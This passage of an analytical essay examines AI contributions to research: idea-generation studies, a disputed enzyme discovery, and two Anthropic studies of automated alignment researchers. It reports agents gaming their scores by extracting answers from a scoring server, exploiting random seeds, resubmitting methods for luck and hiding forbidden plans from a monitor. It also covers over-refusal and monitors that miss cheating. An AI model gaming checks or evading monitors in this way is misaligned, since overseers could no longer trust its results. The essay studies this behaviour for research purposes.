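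But Wyeth also described his standard as "conceptual knowledge production", and a new proof of an old statement may contain no new concept. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, whose daydream about a snake eating its own tail led him to the ring structure of benzene. An idea like that, once explained, helps other people understand the subject and build on it. The commentary reported no comparable idea from a language model as of June 2025. It predicted years of disagreement, because experts judge what is useful or new partly by taste. The mathematical results are much harder to dismiss than anything available then, but experts don't yet understand some of the proofs well enough to say whether they contain new concepts.

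### Who does the selecting

Most of these arguments are about selection. Suppose a model writes 1,000 research ideas, of which 20 are good. A reviewer passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, leaving 16 good ideas and 98 bad ones. Her review raises the share of good ideas from 2% to about 14%, but about six of every seven projects she starts will still fail.

Asking the model for 10,000 ideas gives her ten times as many good and bad ideas, so the share of good ones among those she passes stays at 14%. If she halves the rate at which she passes bad ideas, the share rises to about 25%, roughly what she would get from a model with twice as many good ideas. Adding a second reviewer who is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes would raise the share from 14% to 57%, but one who makes the same mistakes would leave it unchanged. If she tells other people only about her best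 project, they will hear about the model's excellent idea but not the 98 bad ones she also passed.

The three grades of contribution differ in who does this work. With inspiration, the person does nearly all of it. In an assisted result, the person picks out or repairs the model's idea. In an autonomous result, a program, an experiment or the model itself does the selecting. FunSearch came close to an autonomous result because a program scored every attempt, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The proof in Ghrist's paper was an assisted result at best.

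### Ideas rated on paper and after the work

Anecdotes don't reveal how many ideas a researcher threw away. A controlled study can avoid this problem by fixing in advance which ideas it will judge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in natural language processing each write one idea for a project on prompting, or how to instruct language models. They chose from seven topics, including safety, coding and mathematics. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

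All the proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the model's proposals from the human ones were right half the time. Seventy-nine researchers then rated the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas scored 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. Differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were too small to be statistically reliable.

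The researchers' ideas were probably not their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of their own past ideas, well below the ideas people usually spend years on.

The study also found a problem with Leike's hope of picking the best of a million ideas. Of the 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, and later batches contained more and more repeats. The ranking was also unreliable. The agent's ranker correctly distinguished accepted from rejected conference papers 71% of the time, but its judgments of the study's ideas matched the reviewers' only 53% of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another 56% of the time. When Si picked the model's ideas by hand, their average scores rose on every measure.

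A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested what happens when people carry out the ideas. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study, within a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received a human's idea and 24 a model's, without being told which. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

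| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas ended up with higher average scores, but with only 43 projects, that gap could be due to chance. So the model's ideas lost their apparent advantage, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse.

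Much of the fall in scores seems to come from reviewers having more information after the experiments. Beforehand, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see the actual results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers also couldn't carry out all of the model's plans. Six of its ideas called for people to judge the outputs, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. But the fall was still significantly larger for the model's ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out.

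Some of the drop in scores may also be regression to the mean. The 24 model ideas had higher ratings before the experiments than the average model idea in the first study. If that was partly luck, their scores would probably have dropped in any second round of reviews.

The first ratings also correlated only weakly with the second on most measures, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A reviewer who chose the model's most exciting proposals might therefore have done worse than one who chose at random.

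High novelty scores may be partly due to reviewers not having read the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 model-written research documents instead of rating them. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased a published method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work, without giving credit. Reviewers already catch some cases like these. In 80 of the 298 reviews in the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new, whether it came from a person or the model. Copying may be harder to spot in alignment research, where many ideas first appear in forum posts and comments.

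These studies tested models from around 2024, and both studies by Si and colleagues covered only research on prompting. The 2026 TASTE study included much stronger models, but it measured how well they judge proposals and did not compare their ideas with people's. The more durable finding is that experts can't reliably tell from a proposal whether an idea will work. This is true of human ideas too, but a model can produce attractive proposals far faster than people can test them.

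### The dispute over an enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had made a discovery in biology, and within days a biologist said his group had made it first. The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. Biologists normally search for new kinds with software that sorts genes by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, point out that such software misses unusual features nobody thought to list. An expert reading the DNA might notice them, but databases now hold billions of protein sequences, far too many for experts to read.

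The Anthropic team asked Claude agents to look for interesting new examples. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and that the 20 most compelling went forward. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and filed a report for people to review. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work.

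Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' role as "only high-level direction". Some headlines overstated the company's claims. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeating array and a second protein next to it. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

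The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the *New York Times* story, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He also says the group used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says the AI found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

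Mestre sees two possible explanations: his work somehow got into Claude's training data, or Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told CNN that he can't show Anthropic took his work and that he finds the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

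The two groups may also have reached the same result independently, which is common in science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system. If he is right, several groups were already close to this discovery.

The published evidence addresses some of these explanations better than others. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats, and they found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence suggests that the model noticed the pattern in the data and did not simply recall a description of it. It doesn't rule out a leak, because a model trained on Mestre's drafts might have been more likely to treat such a pattern as interesting. It also gives little indication of how far the instructions steered the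 agents. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Even choosing the enzyme required some expertise, since reverse transcriptases already underlie several important tools. The full instructions and the transcripts of all 950 agents would answer most of the questions about human direction, and a search of the training data could address the possible leak.

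If Mestre's dates are right, Anthropic wasn't the first to find the system, but Claude may still have found it without his help. If Anthropic's account is also right, the agents came close to answering on their own the narrow question of whether the data contained an unusual pattern that nobody had described in print. People are still working out what the pattern does, which is the larger part of the discovery.

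Some alignment research works the same way. A company could have hundreds of agents read millions of transcripts from a new model and report behaviour that existing tests don't cover. Researchers could check each report by putting the model in the same situation again, which is much cheaper than an experiment with viruses. Finkelstein thinks AI is better at finding needles in haystacks than at imaginative breakthroughs, and this task requires only that kind of searching.

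### Why new ideas might be rare

Models have read far more than any scientist, so it is puzzling that they don't regularly connect findings from distant fields. Demski thought they probably could make such connections, and cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. By combining these scattered facts, the model could then identify the city as Paris, although no document in that training had said so. Demski acknowledged that the researchers had set the puzzle and knew the answer. Models may have this ability and still seldom use it to find anything new.

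In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that models lack two habits of human thought, one of which is continual learning. A person who spends months on a problem comes to see it differently. Developers normally leave a model's parameters fixed after training, so anything it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves the text. The lack of continual learning would explain a complaint in Demski's discussion that models always feel almost useful for mathematical research but never become useful, however many times one tries. The later mathematical results suggest that written notes can partly substitute for continual learning. OpenAI's agents passed their findings between groups during the work on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge could provide the continuity himself during his months of working with Claude.

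Gwern also suggests that models lack background thinking. A model computes only when someone calls it, while people often make connections when they are idle. Gwern proposes a program that repeatedly picks two concepts at random and asks a model to look for an interesting link between them. A second model judges the answers, and the program stores the few that pass.

Such a program would need an extraordinarily good judge. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million leads to a good idea, there are 50 good ideas to find. A judge that passed 80% of those and only 0.1% of the rest would return 40 good ideas mixed with about 50,000 bad ones. The repeats in the first study by Si and colleagues are indirect evidence that random pairs could still help, because they show how little a model explores when asked the same question repeatedly. The data may have supplied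 the variety in the enzyme search, since the agents had an enormous number of different sequences to examine.

Training may also discourage surprising answers, because it favours likely text and answers that human raters recognise as good. The repeated ideas fit this explanation, but the high novelty ratings seem to contradict it. Both findings would make sense if the model kept repeating a small set of ideas that sounded unusual to reviewers.

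Reinforcement learning on mathematics, by contrast, can reward any answer that passes the check, however odd. This would explain why models have produced their most surprising results in mathematics. But the same pattern would appear if models had unusual ideas in every field and the good ones were easy to find only in mathematics.

Researchers could carry out a random sample of a model's ideas in a field without automatic checks, to tell a shortage of good ideas from a shortage of good judges. The second study by Si and colleagues comes fairly close to this, since the ranker that chose the ideas was hardly better than chance. The model's ideas averaged only 3.4 overall after the experiments, which suggests that good ideas were scarce in 2024 regardless of who judged them. But the human ideas averaged only 4.0, so the study gives little reason to think that the shortage was unique to the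 model. Repeating the study with a current model would take about 100 hours of expert work per idea, though agents might now do much of the coding.

### Ideas in alignment research that came from a model

Few published ideas in alignment research have a documented origin in a model. The execution study contains some of the clearest cases because it recorded who wrote each proposal. Four of the model's 24 ideas were about safety, and Si and colleagues presented two of them among eight examples chosen at random rather than for their success. One, Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, improves a model's robustness by prompting it to generate its own defence strategies. It scored 4.8 overall after the experiments, well above the average for the model's ideas. The other, Adaptive Semantic Masking, also defends a model through prompting and scored 4.5. A safety idea written by a human in the same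 selection, which used several models to imitate the removal of knowledge, scored 5.3.

Both of the model's ideas are modest techniques. They count as assisted results because the model supplied the methods and people implemented and tested them. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that propose and run their own experiments, have since generated similarly practical ideas, using a score to identify which ones worked.

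Examples of models contributing conceptual ideas are harder to find. No model seems to be the acknowledged source of a concept as widely used in the field as debate or scheming. One participant in the 2025 dispute, who works on agent foundations, said that models had directly produced insights useful for that research, but very rarely, and only after the researcher had done 90% of the work of setting up the problem. This is only one person's experience with older models, though it matches Demski's complaint that models repeated his own points back to him.

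The lack of famous examples is only weak evidence that models don't contribute new ideas, because people have no settled practice for crediting models. A theorist who talks to a model every day may not remember which of them first suggested an idea, and her colleagues have no way to find out. She could keep track by writing down her own ideas before each session and saving everything the model writes, including the suggestions she rejects. If she rejected 200 suggestions before accepting one, the model would still deserve credit for that one. But she would have done most of the selecting, and a theorist with worse judgement might have got nothing from the same model.

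## Alignment experiments run against a score

A theorist has to judge each of a model's suggestions herself, but if an experiment can score them automatically, a team of agents can try hundreds in a few days. Anthropic published two such studies in 2026, using agents it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs). In both, people chose the problem and how to score solutions, and the agents scored well above what human researchers had achieved. Anthropic was testing its own models in both studies.

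### Weak teachers and strong students

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem is a stand-in for training AI systems that are more capable than the people giving them feedback. A small model takes the place of the person, and a larger model that of the more capable system. Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiments on models that learn to mislead human raters.

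In the main task, a model is given two chat replies and predicts which one people prefer. The weak teacher, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, labels the training examples, some of them wrongly. The strong student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, learns from those labels without access to the correct ones. The student can probably judge replies better than the teacher, so the aim is to bring out that ability without passing on the teacher's mistakes.

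The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

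### Nine agents with a shared forum

Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated computing environment. The agents could train models, exchange code and post findings on a shared forum. They had no access to the correct labels, so to test a method, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Each agent was given a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and then decided for itself what to try.

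Two researchers on the study first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Together they worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

One of their methods, which scored 0.93, relied on the fact that a model should prefer the same reply whichever order the two appear in. The agent made small random changes to the student's parameters, then moved the parameters in whichever direction made the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the replies were swapped. This step needs no labels. The method also searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track the right answer, and gave more weight to training examples where that pattern agreed with the teacher.

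Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive but called a few alien. They also say many directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents.

The starting points mattered a great deal, because without them the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human PGR, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. Stricter guidance made results worse. In smaller development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they had no set workflow. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment first and commit to full training only if it worked. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also gave much worse results, partly because many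 ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Si and colleagues had found the same when researchers carried out a model's proposals.

### What the 0.97 is worth

The comparison with people shows that the agents' search was productive, but not that an agent is a better researcher than a person. The two authors only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time.

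The score is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a test set that guides hundreds of choices is no longer an independent check. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical answers and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, where the human baseline was about half that. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It depended on the strong student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

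Wen and colleagues tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences because they only asked it to choose between A and B, without reasoning first.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* led with this failure. The full report identifies the failed method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although both The Decoder and Anthropic describe it as the agents' best. The method behind the 0.97 may therefore never have had a production test, so the failure is weaker evidence about the record score than the headline suggests. It still shows that a method can do well on two small models without improving a large one.

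### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program. They also grouped the programs by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups contained more errors. Because of these tricks, Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the search itself.

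Agents also extracted answers from the scoring server. For each of the five test questions they were least sure about, they submitted their predictions once with answer A and once with answer B, leaving everything else unchanged. The higher score revealed the right answer. On a test of 1,000 questions, with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, correcting five answers would add at most 0.025 to the PGR. With enough submissions, though, an agent could recover the entire answer key.

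Agents also exploited chance differences between training runs. A run's result depends partly on its random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

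Testing on harder questions of the same kind doesn't reliably expose such tricks either. In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions. The most-common-answer trick wouldn't help a person supervise a much more capable system, because it makes no use of the supervisor.

People did a good deal of work in the study besides choosing the research directions, though Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 454* (2026) that this choice was "the only meaningful role a human played." They picked the problem and the two models, built three datasets, and removed patterns that would have given the answers away. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a student couldn't guess the label from how hard the question was. They also decided which successes counted as cheating.

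### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with ten faults that developers already try to remove from their models. The researchers found a small open model that showed each one clearly. They first published the work in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

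For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with enough detail to reproduce them. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeated the following steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes a short paper on its first choice, covering the reasoning, the training data and the settings. The harness freezes this text before any results exist, so the agent can't change its story afterwards.
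3. One monitoring model reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checks that the paper describes what the code does.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result. The agent then starts a new session with only a file of notes on what it has tried.

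This design closes some of the loopholes in the first study. An agent submits a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never sees the test questions, so it can't change one answer to see how the score changes.

For each failure, the agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark is the improvement from training divided by the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. A model that answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards has closed half of the gap. The formula has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the teacher and a perfect result as the ceiling.

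The harness combines these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. For shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.03 and its cube root is about 0.31, whereas the ordinary average is 0.4. The combined score is zero if any share is zero, and the harness also gives zero when a benchmark result gets worse. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on another.

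The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were working towards, as Chen and colleagues reported in the first version:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately "knows" is false when under pressure | 82% |
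| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
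| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Whether the improvements carried over

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten, the top method on the leaderboard did better than the untrained model. The improvements also appeared when they applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The hidden benchmarks are fairly easy tests, because each measured the same kind of misconduct as the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a different set of text-adventure games from the same collection.

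Scores on the hidden benchmark also helped determine which of the leading methods were tested further, so the cleanest evidence comes from an audit that played no part in that selection. Chen and colleagues ran this audit with Petri, a tool for the kind of automated audit that Leike describes, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

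The improvement varied a lot, even between failures with similar benchmark results. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the safest possible score. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the benchmark results would have expected both problems to be mostly solved.

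Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner but within the noise. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. The last and most laborious part of the search may have improved the benchmark results without making the models much safer, but Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to establish this.

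Using several benchmarks proved essential. When one team worked towards a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three teams that each worked towards a single jailbreak benchmark also improved the score they could see, but scores on the other benchmarks barely changed on average.

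The agents also needed a check against excessive refusal, because a model that refuses everything would look very safe in an audit of harmful behaviour. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the harness rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best version to pass every check scored 22.

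### The cost in other abilities

A method could also score zero for damaging the model's general abilities. The harness tested knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

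Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, and in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is higher because the tests shared prompts and some models, but the training very probably did some harm.

The revised wording reflects this better. The abstract first described the methods as "preserving general capability" and now says "largely preserving". An intermediate version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has the softer phrase but the old title. Chen and colleagues had also written that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. They now refer to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and models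 graded some of the answers. Anthropic's own summary makes the stronger claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

### Training a stronger Claude model

In most of the study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. The plan to automate alignment research instead needs today's models to help align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had been through some, but not most, of its alignment training. The two models are close in capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

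Sonnet 5 could only write training data and had to address all ten failures together. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best set contained only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

The two percentages don't measure the same achievement. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final result, and the experiment had no separate hidden test. Anthropic's production training also has to address many problems beyond these ten. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that developers normally do.

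These differences make efficiency claims hard to interpret. Anthropic calls the method "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its own procedure. If that ratio counts training examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. Chen and colleagues make a more modest claim based on two published open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons between answers, or roughly 125 and 580 times as many examples as this method. But the developers of those models were trying to produce a generally helpful model, while this method was used to improve ten scores on an already partly aligned checkpoint.

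### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents overtook that idea after 6.4 hours on average.

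The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. This put them at a serious disadvantage, because a single weakness reduces a method's score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. An agent in the same position would have read the result, found the weak benchmark and tried again. If a team of agents scored its methods at a steady rate over the full 48 hours, it had tried about 20 by the time it overtook the best human idea.

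The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement noise, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The methods did differ in quality, so noise explains only part of the lead, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the agents' figure upwards.

The most striking figures in Anthropic's summary are not directly comparable. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. Depending on how that is read, the best human idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, which is impressive for a proposal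 that nobody had a chance to test.

That idea was also much like the winning one. Both trained the model on its own answers, teaching it to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The agent's main addition was to pair otherwise identical prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model had to learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. The researcher had also foreseen this problem and added examples with true premises to prevent it.

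Chen's team could compare ability more fairly by letting the human researchers see their scores and make as many attempts as the agents, or by comparing the researchers' ideas with each agent's first proposal. But people would rarely get 150 attempts in practice, because their time costs too much. Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour, whereas an agent costs about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of the processors they train on, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea. The experiment shows that agents can try many methods cheaply, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

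### Starting points and familiar methods

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 new runs, each from one researcher's idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. Giving each of the five agents on a team a different human idea didn't help either. The teams explored more widely at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

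This seems to conflict with the first study, in which different starting points helped a great deal. One possible reason is that the agents in the second study began with a detailed survey of published methods, which are human ideas too. The experiment therefore shows only that these agents didn't need another suggestion from a researcher when they already had human research to draw on.

The agents' proposals support this explanation. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly with an established algorithm. The agents usually contributed details and combinations. The winning method for sycophancy first used activation steering, a known technique that adjusts a model's internal activity, to make the model less sycophantic.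 It then trained the unadjusted model to imitate the adjusted one. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain training on example answers, the best result fell from 26% of the gap to 6% or less, so choosing a better training objective mattered.

To see whether agents could be more original, Chen and colleagues required in two runs that a judging model with web access find a proposal surprising before the agent could test it. On the judges' scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human researchers' ideas for those failures had averaged 36 and 41, slightly below the agents' winning methods without the rule.

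Originality had mixed effects on safety. The unusual power-seeking method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and did far better in the audit. The unusual sycophancy method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but was barely better than no training in the audit, so the score went up while the behaviour it was supposed to measure hardly changed. Each result comes from a single run.

### Cheating in the second study

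Chen and colleagues expected some cheating. It had been common in the weak-to-strong study, and they also cite it in *PostTrainBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Rank and colleagues that tests whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a language model. They had Claude models read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%).

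In 26 of the 39 attempts, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

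The true rate could be higher, because the monitors count only the cheating they detect. They belong to the same family of models as the agents and may share their blind spots. The agents also often wrote down what they were doing, which made their cheating easier to detect. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could manipulate the scoring or report only its best runs. Researchers could estimate how much the monitors miss by planting known examples of cheating among the records and counting how many the monitors find.

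### Judging the contribution

Both studies easily meet the requirement that the model supply an essential part of the work. The agents proposed the methods, wrote the code, ran the training and interpreted the results. In the second study, the runs without human ideas were nearly autonomous, because the agents worked alone once people had chosen the failure, the benchmarks and the rules. The 0.97 result in the first study falls between assisted and autonomous, since people supplied the starting points and removed the entries that relied on cheating.

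The second study has the stronger evidence of correctness. An audit that played no part in selecting the methods found improvements in almost every case, although the improvement for deception was much smaller than the benchmarks implied. In the first study, the best method's transfer to mathematics is more convincing evidence for it than the 0.97 score. Claude models worked as researchers, monitors, auditors and judges in the second study, so independent checks would be valuable. Both teams have released their code, so other groups can run these checks.

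Nobody seems to have published these exact methods before, but most of those in the second study combine known techniques in fairly predictable ways, as does much useful human research. On the judges' scale, a score between 21 and 40 means a close or obvious variant of earlier work, and one between 41 and 60 means a sensible but less obvious adaptation. Of the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking, one scored in the lower range and the other in the higher.

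The results matter to alignment to the extent that the scores track what people care about. A company could use the second study's methods now to reduce faults that it knows about and can measure, provided it also measured the loss in instruction-following. Weak-to-strong supervision could matter more in the long run. Anthropic suggests that a method that worked across many subjects could train agents to judge fuzzier research tasks, but the test on Claude Sonnet 4 failed, so nobody has shown this yet.

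Chen and colleagues identify two kinds of failure that this approach can't easily address. Some are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, so the agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, in which case a team could no longer test 150 methods in a weekend.

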